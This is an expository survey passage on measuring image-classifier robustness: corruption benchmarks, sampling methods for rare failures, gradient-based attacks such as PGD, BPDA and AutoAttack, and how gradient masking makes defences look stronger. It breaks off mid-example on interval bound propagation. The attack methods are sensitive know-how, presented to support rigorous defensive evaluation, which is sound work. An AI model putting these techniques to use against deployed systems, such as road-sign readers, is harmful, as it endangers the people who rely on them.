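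The main score is the mean corruption error, which averages a network's errors on corrupted images relative to those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and the mean corruption error fell from 100% to 76.7%. Most of this progress came from better accuracy on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the additional errors that the corruptions caused, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

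Progress also varied by corruption. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet on images with altered brightness, but 89% as many on images blurred as if by frosted glass. ResNeXt-50 had nearly the same clean error as ResNet-50, at 22.9%, but a lower mean corruption error, at 68.2%. A larger version, ResNeXt-101, reached 62.2%, and corruptions increased its error by 80% as much as they increased AlexNet's. In these experiments, architecture and size could improve robustness by more than clean accuracy would suggest.

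A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, uses short sequences in which the picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When an image gradually changed scale, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. On a smaller version of the benchmark, adversarial logit pairing reduced such changes by 41% relative to an ordinary network. Other researchers had already broken this method as a defence against attacks, so a method can fail against attackers and still help with ordinary disturbances.

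All these results are from 2019 and do not show how current models perform. The original scores are also harder to compare with those of newer models, because the benchmark assumes that the network has not trained on its corruptions. Current models learn from enormous collections of web images, which probably include many that are blurred, compressed or foggy. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with the benchmark's 15 corruptions, and a tester would need new ones to measure how the model handles unfamiliar corruptions.

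Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that fitting a network to the benchmark's corruptions would make it look more robust than it is. They cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types. They also supplied four extra corruptions for development, so that the 15 test corruptions can stay unseen until the end. The extra four are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation.

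Results from Zhang and colleagues show how much training on the test noise can raise a score. At strength 0.12, the ordinary ResNet-18 correctly classified 47.1% of images with uniform noise, while a version trained on uniform noise correctly classified 70.5%. On Gaussian noise of the same nominal strength, the noise-trained version was right on 49.3% of images, compared with 30.6% for the ordinary network. Part of the improvement therefore carried over, but accuracy was much lower than the uniform-noise result alone would suggest.

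ImageNet-C's list of corruptions is also incomplete. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it contains no occlusions, translations or rotations (ImageNet-P has the last two). The score gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although a road camera in northern Norway will be exposed to far more snow than one in Dubai. Only physical trials can show whether performance in simulated snow predicts performance in real snow.

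### How many trials a low failure rate takes

Corruption tests typically find error rates of several per cent or more, which a few thousand images can measure. Safety requirements are often much stricter. If a network fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials. If one failure occurs, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs 4.7 million trials to reach the same conclusion.

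A network can meet the requirement and still fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in two million, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. A developer who wants to pass reliably needs a network with a failure rate well below the limit, or a longer test that allows a few failures.

Measuring a failure rate takes even more trials than bounding it. As *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes, estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes around 10ʳ⁺² samples. For a failure probability of one in a million, that is 100 million samples, of which about 100 fail.

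These trial counts are feasible for small networks but grow quickly. In a 2018 experiment by Webb and colleagues, 5 million runs of an image classifier with about 2 million parameters took around an hour. At that speed, 3 million trials take 36 minutes, and the 3 billion needed to show a rate below one in a billion take 25 days. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) cite aviation guidance that limits certain failures to one in a billion per hour of operation. A camera that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If every error caused such a failure and errors were independent, the permitted error rate per image would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

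The trials must also be independent, and tests on many noisy copies of the same photograph are not. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 noisy copies of each of 3,000 road-sign photographs and sees no errors. This is good evidence about those 3,000 photographs, but for all the signs a car will meet, the effective sample size is closer to 3,000 than to 3 million. Up to 0.1% of signs could therefore still have a serious weakness, and testing more noisy copies of the same photographs would not reduce that figure.

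### Searching for rare failures

Plain sampling records whether each noisy copy fails and ignores how close the others came. Webb and colleagues use this extra information in a technique called adaptive multi-level splitting. For each noisy copy, they compute

s = (highest score of any wrong label) − (score of the right label)

The network fails when s is zero or more. The algorithm breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

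1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the input and keep the 1,000 with the highest s. The lowest s among them becomes the first level.
2. Duplicate these at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy through a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. The steps follow a rule that keeps the copies distributed like the original noise, restricted to values above that level.
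4. Repeat from the new copies until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that passed each level.

The flat-boundary example from the previous section, with r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, has a failure probability of about 3 in 10 million. The algorithm would pass six levels with a probability of 0.1 each and a last one with a probability of about 0.3, and the product, 0.1⁶ × 0.3, matches that failure probability.

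Webb and colleagues used 1,000 steps per copy in the collision test described below. With that setting, the algorithm needs about 10 million network runs per level, or about 60 million for this example. Plain sampling would need about 350 million for an error of 10%. The advantage of splitting grows rapidly as failures become rarer. For a failure probability of one in a trillion, splitting takes a little over 100 million runs, while plain sampling takes 100 trillion.

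The splitting method was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Plain sampling, with ten billion samples per property, failed to find violations for 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172, usually in about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On larger image classifiers, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

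That agreement is reassuring, but it covers only the easier cases, since there is usually nothing to compare the estimate with when failures are very rare. Copies that move too little between levels can also bias the estimate. Images with more pixels needed more steps for the same accuracy. The algorithm stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a chosen threshold, so a result of zero does not prove that failures are impossible.

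Importance sampling instead draws noise from a shifted distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure to correct for the shift. In the flat-boundary example, if the tester centres the noise on the nearest point of the boundary, half the samples fail. About 570 samples are then enough to estimate the failure probability to within 10%, compared with 350 million without the shift. This reduction depends on knowing where the boundary is.

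A real network may have several regions of failure, and a distribution centred on one can miss the rest. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed handling this with abstract interpretation, which approximates a network's behaviour over whole regions. It marks out an area that includes every failure and some harmless inputs, and importance sampling then estimates the failure probability within that area. Webb and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it is known to work poorly in many dimensions. Levy and Katz add that a few samples with very large weights can distort the estimate.

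Newer methods try to reduce these problems. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with subset simulation, which, like splitting, divides a rare event into more common ones. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) focuses on systems with several separate failure regions. Methods that gradually adapt their samples may miss some of these regions. Both papers come from general engineering reliability, and their methods could be useful for neural networks. However, image classifiers have far more inputs than most engineering models, so good results on those models would not show that the methods work on classifiers.

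### Extrapolating from ordinary samples

RoMA, a method by Levy and Katz, estimates how often noise makes a network fail without searching for rare failures. It runs the network on about 1,000 noisy copies of an image and records the highest confidence the network gives any wrong label on each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine how often they exceed a threshold. Levy and Katz set the threshold at 60% because they argue that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. Wrong answers with less than 60% confidence therefore don't count as failures.

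In the worked example, the values have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so if the values are normally distributed, around 4% of noisy copies should exceed it. A tester who has drawn 10,000 copies doesn't need this estimate, because they can count the roughly 400 failures. Extrapolation is useful only when failures are too rare to count, which is also when the normal assumption is hardest to check.

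The raw values usually violate this assumption. On a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, they were normally distributed for only 1,282 of the 10,000 test images. RoMA then applies a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each value x with (xᵏ − 1)/k, or with its logarithm if k = 0, with k chosen to make the distribution as close to normal as possible. If the transformed values still fail a normality test, RoMA reports failure. With uniform noise of up to 0.04 per pixel, it produced a result for 90.5% of the images. It failed more often when the noise was very weak or very strong.

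Levy and Katz's claim that the normality test guarantees sound results seems too strong. A test on 1,000 values can show that most of the distribution looks normal, but the sample almost certainly includes no values from the part of the tail that represents one failure in a million. A confidence score also can't exceed 1, whereas a normal distribution has no upper limit.

Estimating the probability of rare failures from a fitted curve can be inaccurate. In a study of slope failures, *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026), a lognormal curve fitted to ordinary samples gave a failure probability of 0.24%, 2.7 times the more precise estimate of 0.091% from importance sampling. The curve overestimated the risk in this case, but it could underestimate it in others. These failures were also fairly common, and the error could be much larger when extrapolating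 to one-in-a-million events.

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) extends RoMA to language models. It also compares RoMA with an exact method on networks small enough for both, where the results differed by at most 1%. On some networks for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA finished within 16 minutes, while the exact method had not finished after 24 hours. Accuracy to within one percentage point is enough to distinguish a pass rate of 95% from one of 99%, but it provides little support for a claimed failure rate of one in a million, which is 10,000 times smaller than that margin.

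RoMA's most useful finding is that robustness varies between classes. The average failure probability was 2.89% for cats and 2.77% for both birds and dogs, but only 0.61% for trucks and 0.63% for cars. These rates are high enough that plain sampling could confirm them, so the finding doesn't depend much on the assumption of a normal distribution. Levy and Katz suggest setting separate requirements for each class. For example, a regulator might require a road-sign reader to fail less often on stop signs than on parking signs.

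### Attackers and unfamiliar noise

A network can pass a noise test and still fail under attack, as the flat-boundary example showed. This happened with the ordinary ResNet-18 network, which classified 97.6% of noisy copies correctly at strength 0.03 but had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Training on uniform noise raised accuracy on noisy copies to 99.1%, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 0%. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit, since the inputs an attacker would use may be too rare for it to find, or may even have zero probability under the chosen noise.

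Training against attacks, by contrast, improved both results. Zhang and colleagues trained a third ResNet-18 on images altered by a gradient-based attack. It was right on 99.6% of noisy copies at strength 0.03, and its accuracy under attack was 46.3%. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for random noise.

The noise scores count only images that the network classified correctly without noise, and training against attacks reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.9% to 83.8%. Multiplying each network's noise score by its clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images that it classifies correctly in noise. At noise strength 0.03, this share is 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the attack-trained one. At strength 0.12, the shares are 45% and 80%. The ordinary network would therefore be better for a camera with mild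 noise if attacks are unlikely.

A noise test is equally uninformative about noise that differs from what it sampled, even if only in strength. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier while training it to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its probability of failure fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 rounds of training, which a test limited to the smaller changes would have missed.

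The confidence interval for the failure rate accounts only for error from the finite sample, and it assumes that the noise distribution is right. If 3 million trials with independent Gaussian noise produce no failures, the upper bound of one in a million holds for that noise. It does not apply when a damaged sensor adds the same stripe to every image, and the network could then fail every time.

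## Tests with deliberate attacks

In an attack test, the tester uses an algorithm to search for a change within the perturbation budget that makes the network fail, instead of drawing changes at random. Anyone can confirm a success by running the network once on the altered image and measuring the size of the change. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because the network may be robust or the search may be poor. Researchers have repeatedly published defences as robust after weak tests, and others have then broken them with better attacks.

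### Projected gradient descent

The most widely used attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It requires a loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on the correct label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. For an image of a stop sign, the loss is 0.11 if the network assigns "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it assigns 0.1.

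The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each of the image's 150,528 colour values. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. An attacker with white-box access can compute all of them in one backward pass through the network. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack then repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, y is the correct label and α is the step size. The sign function turns every slope into +1 or −1, so every colour value moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. The ℓ∞ norm limits only the largest single change, so the attacker gains nothing by moving some values less than others. Although the name says "descent", the attack climbs.

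The projection Π brings the image back within the budget. Suppose a colour value starts at 0.500 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The value may range from 0.469 to 0.531, so if a step takes it to 0.535, the projection sets it to 0.531. The projection also keeps every value between 0 and 1. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the budget.

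The result of an attack depends on where the search begins, so testers usually run the attack from several random points within the budget. They count the image as a failure if any run succeeds.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran PGD with 20 steps and three random starts on three versions of a small network that recognises clothing in 28×28 greyscale images. One version had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered.

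| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack-measured accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Attack-measured accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The ordinary network failed on all 10,000 test images, and no later test can improve that result. The second network's 73.0% is only an upper bound, so later tests could lower it.

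### Why an unsuccessful attack proves so little

PGD uses only the slope at its current position. It can stall on a flat stretch, overshoot with steps that are too large, or run out of steps. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the last problem. A defence that combines several diverse networks had 48% accuracy when its developers tested it with 10 steps of PGD, but 0% with 100 steps.

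In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe an asymmetry in which a defender has to show that no attack can work, but an attacker needs only one that does.

Durgule tested whether the course of an attack reveals how robust a network is by recording every step of PGD at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, which is unsurprising because their accuracies at this ε were also similar, 73.0% and 75.3%. Durgule concluded that loss is a poor guide to robustness because the networks' accuracies differ by nearly 60 percentage points, but that gap comes from attacks at ε = 0.2.

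The results on gradient direction are more convincing. Durgule measured how closely successive gradients aligned, with 1 meaning identical directions. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, though their accuracy at this budget was almost the same. Close alignment is therefore not a reliable sign of either weakness or robustness, at least for this one small network and dataset.

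### Gradient masking

Some defences make PGD fail without making the network harder to fool. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before the network classifies the image. Values of 0.63 and 0.64 both become 0.6, so a tiny change has no effect. The slope is therefore zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. But a budget of 8/255 allows 0.63 to rise to 0.66, which rounds to 0.7. If enough values cross such thresholds, the network can still misclassify the image.

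Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides the gradient but leaves the weakness in place. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily has this effect, and they distinguish three kinds.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step such as rounding or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the defence changes the image or the network at random.
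- Vanishing or exploding gradients become uselessly small or large, usually because the defence runs a long chain of computations before it classifies the image.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is an attack on defences that shatter gradients. It runs the full defence to get the network's output, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the step that shatters gradients with a smooth one that behaves similarly. If that step is rounding, the attack can compute the gradient as if no rounding took place, since the rounded value is close to the original. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but usually good enough over many iterations.

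For stochastic gradients, they used Expectation over Transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws. If tᵢ is one random transformation of the image, the attack follows

(1/n) · Σ ∇L(tᵢ(x), y)

One defence that Athalye and colleagues attacked resizes each image and pads its edges at random. Its developers' strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 32.8%, and they called an attack over more random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradient over the random resizing and padding.

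Defences with vanishing or exploding gradients often process the image in a long loop before classifying it. The attack can instead search over different variables, chosen so that the loop doesn't change the images they produce. It can then skip the loop when computing the gradient.

Masking can even make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The developers had trained the encoded network only against a weak attack, so it was less able to resist a stronger one.

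### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make test results depend less on how well each tester tunes an attack. It has no settings to adjust and combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE is PGD with cross-entropy loss and a step size that adjusts itself.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
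- Square alters square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's scores, so masking the gradient does not stop it.

The second loss exists because cross-entropy can fail for purely numerical reasons. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If the highest logit is far above the others, the computer rounds the top probability to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero. The difference-of-logits ratio is

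−(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit for the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so large scores do not flatten it.

Pintor and colleagues re-tested seven published defences on 100 images each, and their results illustrate why it makes sense to combine attacks. The last column gives the accuracy after they fixed the faults they found in the original test.

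| Defence | Original test | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Repaired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (training that produces extreme scores) | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all (each layer keeps only its strongest signals) | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of altered images | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
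| JPEG compression of the input | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (an extra class for suspicious images) | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Against defensive distillation, APGD-CE succeeded on almost no images, while APGD-DLR succeeded on all of them. Against the detector, APGD-CE was far stronger than APGD-DLR. A tester who had used only the weaker attack in either case would have reported a nearly useless defence as robust.

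For the same reason, the final score should count an image as a failure if any attack breaks it. Suppose one attack breaks 30 of 100 images and another breaks a different 30. Accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, but the final score is 40%. Athalye and colleagues recommended this rule in 2018.

The two APGD attacks missed weaknesses in two defences. They left k-winners-take-all with at least 28% accuracy, compared with 9% in the repaired test, and JPEG compression with at least 51%, compared with 1%. Repairing each test required knowledge of how the defence worked.

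### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one the tester designs after the defence is complete, using everything the threat model allows an attacker to know. Such attacks often use BPDA and averaged gradients, but the tester still has to decide where to apply them and which loss to use.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that almost every new defence came with a test its developers called adaptive, up from about a third in 2018 and close to none in 2017. They attacked 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of them all, in most cases to that of an undefended network. All but one of the development teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

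The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those the defences' developers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to choose a loss that does not track whether the attack succeeds, so that even maximising it perfectly would not reliably fool the network.

Defences that try to detect altered images were often tested with a feature adversary. To disguise an altered image of a stop sign, for example, the attacker picks an ordinary photograph of a speed limit sign and changes the stop sign image until its internal representation at one of the network's layers matches that of the photograph. A detector that examines that layer or later ones then has little evidence of the alteration, because the altered image resembles a normal photograph there.

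In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. Later work has automated parts of the process. Adaptive AutoAttack, for example, tries many combinations of attack settings and losses. According to Pintor and colleagues, it outperforms AutoAttack but needs much more computation. But it can only choose from predefined options, while a human attacker can read the defence's code and design a loss for it. The 2020 conclusion also predates AI systems that can write and debug such code, so it may soon stop being true, if it hasn't already.

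### Signs of a broken test

Some results show that an attack isn't working properly. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should not do better. But in the developers' own tests of the thermometer encoding defense, a black-box attack using images designed to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%.

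Athalye and colleagues list four more warning signs: one large step works better than many small ones, random sampling finds failures that a gradient-based attack misses, a larger budget does not produce more failures, and some attacks fail even with an unlimited budget. The last is a warning sign because an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the stop sign with a picture of something else.

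Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for tests with deliberate attacks in 2019. Researchers mostly neglected the guidelines because they are hard to apply, according to Pintor and colleagues, who therefore turned six common faults in these tests into automatic checks.

| Fault in the test | What triggers the alarm | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the defence has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
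| The loss is random or very jagged | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over random draws |
| The software returns the last image instead of the best one | An earlier image in the same run fooled the network | Keep the best image |
| The attack stops too early | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a different step size |
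| The attack ignores part of the defence | The altered image fools a simplified copy but not the full system | Attack the full system |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The first four repairs are fairly mechanical. The last two usually require someone to study the defence, and Pintor and colleagues did not automate them. They also warn that the absence of alarms does not prove a defence is robust, just as software that passes its tests may still have bugs.

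Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD-CE and APGD-DLR on six more recent defences, and the alarm for a stuck search went off for all six. For five of them, it went off on two to five of the ten images checked, and for the sixth, by Stutz and colleagues, on all ten. Pintor and colleagues called all these evaluations unreliable. The warning is reasonable, but the alarm does not measure how much the evaluations overstate accuracy at the actual budget.

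A later study by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, suggests that the overstatement varies widely. They also tested networks by Stutz and by Rebuffi, whose defence was among the other five. With AutoAttack, they measured 61.9% for the Rebuffi network, close to the 64% and 65% that Pintor and colleagues had measured. For the Stutz network, they measured 0%, compared with 90% in the earlier test. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups may not have used identical networks or the same rule for counting errors.

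### The record of overturned claims

Three re-evaluations from 2018 to 2020 made researchers much more sceptical of attack tests. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations whose developers had claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for all but one they measured lower accuracy than the developers had reported. Tramèr and colleagues then broke all 13 defences they had chosen.

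These counts are not failure rates for defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as another. The 2018 selection is closer to a complete set, but it covers only one conference. Even so, peer review and the developers' own tests had clearly failed to catch serious errors.

Both defences that survived in 2018 were forms of adversarial training. The stronger one, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The other kept 15% at about half that ε. The developers of both had made modest claims and had already tested against strong attacks. Athalye and colleagues noted that Madry and colleagues had run all the checks for obfuscated gradients.

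### Unreliable software and unequal computing budgets

Two programs with the same name may not run the same attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, where each forward pass and each backward pass through the network counted as one query. A simple version of PGD uses two queries per step, so it could run for about 1,000 steps.

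Their main measure, optimality, compares each attack with the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image. It uses the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, which is smaller for a stronger attack:

optimality = (B − A_attack) / (B − A_best)

B is the area if no attack succeeded, which equals the clean accuracy times the budget at which the best results break every image. For example, if B is 0.09, the best results leave an area of 0.03, and an attack leaves 0.045, then the attack's optimality is (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.03), or 75%.

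On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%. The version in ART, a public software library, scored about 26%. ART's version started from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its limited number of queries before trying smaller changes. The random restarts therefore weakened the attack, although they usually strengthen one.

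An attack's original code is not always the best version. On ImageNet, one attack's original code scored 36% for ℓ2 changes and 39% for ℓ∞ changes, while another library's version scored 96% and 97%. The original used cross-entropy as its loss, and the other version used the difference-of-logits ratio. Cinà and colleagues also found attacks that crashed on certain inputs. In 2022, Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the network.

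A weak implementation of an attack makes every network tested with it look more robust than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of this work by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, therefore advises users to audit attack software before relying on it, especially for safety-critical systems or regulation. A test report should at least name the library and its version, the loss, and the number of steps and restarts.

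Equal query limits are useful for comparing attacks, but they should not be part of a robustness claim. Athalye and colleagues point out that taking ten seconds to break instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Real attackers can make as many queries as their resources allow. No single attack reached 100% optimality in AttackBench, so even a well-implemented attack leaves room for improvement.

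### Scores in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed perturbation budget ε. It flags a result as potentially flawed if the Square attack finds more failures than the gradient-based attacks, which suggests gradient masking. A later section covers the effect of choosing a single ε.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 30 defended networks from RobustBench and other sources. They used 1,000 images per test, so scores near 50% have a margin of error of about three percentage points. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the two best networks both scored 67.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the best scored 53.9%. These are not official leaderboard scores, and the leaderboard may include stronger networks. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47% in 2018, but the best networks tested still misclassify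 about a third of the images after changes that people can barely see.

Scionis and colleagues also built an alternative to AutoAttack from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error. One run estimates the size of that change for each image, and therefore the whole robustness curve. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the option that improves optimality most per extra query. The options included several attack methods, random restarts, and targeted runs towards each of the nine most likely wrong labels. They selected combinations using 17 networks and tested them on the other 13, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

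They then compared accuracy at AutoAttack's budgets. The table shows how often the new combinations found at least as many failures as AutoAttack on the 13 test networks.

| Norm | At least as strong as AutoAttack, 12,000 queries | Average difference in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 networks | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 networks | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 networks | 0.2 points higher |

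The largest difference was for an ImageNet network at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. Its robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination, so AutoAttack had overstated it by at least 4.8 percentage points on these images. For ℓ∞ changes, which researchers have studied most, the two methods' results differ so little that AutoAttack seems hard to improve on with attacks of this kind.

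The new combinations contain only white-box attacks that use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these combinations cannot faithfully test defences that mask gradients, so AutoAttack's Square attack, which does not use gradients, is still useful.

They also suggest a way to save computation when comparing two defences. If a new defence does worse after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, they argue, the tester can reject it, because further queries can only lower its score. This is a sensible way to screen candidates, but it does not prove which defence is more robust, because the established defence's score is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it enough to reverse the ranking.

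### CLEVER, a score without an attack

An attack gives an upper bound on an image's breaking point, whereas a security claim needs a lower bound. In 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a score that estimates such a lower bound without running an attack. Let g(x) be the network's score for the correct label minus its score for some other label. The network prefers the wrong label once g falls below zero. If g never changes faster than L per unit of distance in a region around the image, then reaching an error within that region takes a change of at least

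r = g(x) / L

For example, if the correct label leads by 2 and the steepest slope, L, is 8, any change that causes an error must be at least 0.25 in size. This bound is guaranteed only with the true value of L, which is very hard to compute for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. It computes the gradient at many random points near the image, records the steepest slope in each batch of points, and fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima. The estimate of L is the upper limit of the fitted distribution.

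In the same year, Goodfellow objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and that gradient masking can make CLEVER overstate robustness. The defence that rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth, for example, makes the slope zero at nearly every random point. CLEVER would then estimate L as zero and rate the image as safe throughout the region, even if a small change causes an error. The theorem behind the formula does not apply here, because a function that jumps in steps has no finite steepest slope, but a tester could not tell this from the sampled gradients.

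Weng and colleagues replied by extending CLEVER with BPDA, which uses the slope of a smooth function in place of steps such as rounding. This answers the objection when the tester knows which part of the defence masks the gradient. But adaptive attacks need the same knowledge, so CLEVER shares the main difficulty of attack tests. Its random sampling can also miss a small region where the slope is very steep, just as a noise test can miss a rare failure.

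CLEVER is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to supporting a security claim. An attack can at least prove that a failure exists by producing an image that causes it. To prove that no failure exists within the budget, a tester needs a bound on the network's behaviour that holds at every point in the region, including points no attack or sample has reached.

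## Mathematical proofs of robustness

A verifier tries to bound a network's output over every input within the perturbation budget at once. If it succeeds, no attack within that budget can work, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Verifiers can now determine whether a small network is robust in most cases, but they often fail on larger networks or budgets, and training a network to be easy to verify usually reduces its accuracy.

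### What a verifier has to show

For a photograph of a stop sign, the verifier tries to prove that the network scores "stop sign" higher than every other label under every allowed change to the image. Let y be the score for "stop sign" minus the score for one other label. The verifier looks for the smallest y over the region of all allowed versions of the image, and the property holds if this minimum is above zero for each of the other labels. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the region is a box because each colour value has its own fixed range.

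A run can end in three ways:

- Proved: y is above zero everywhere in the region.
- Counterexample: the verifier has found an allowed input for which y is zero or less.
- Undecided: the bounds are too loose to settle the matter, or time has run out.

A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. An incomplete verifier is faster because it uses approximate bounds, but it may fail to reach an answer no matter how long it runs. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the best current tools combine the two approaches. With either type of verifier, a proof covers only the region around one image, so each image needs a separate proof.

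### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to bound a network is to replace every number with an interval and pass the intervals through the network layer by layer. Take a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, both equal to 0.5, and a budget of 0.1. Each input then lies in [0.4, 0.6]. The network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.8)

y = h2 − h1 + 0.1

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without any perturbation, y is 0.3. The interval calculation goes as follows:

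1. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so h1 is in [0, 0.2].
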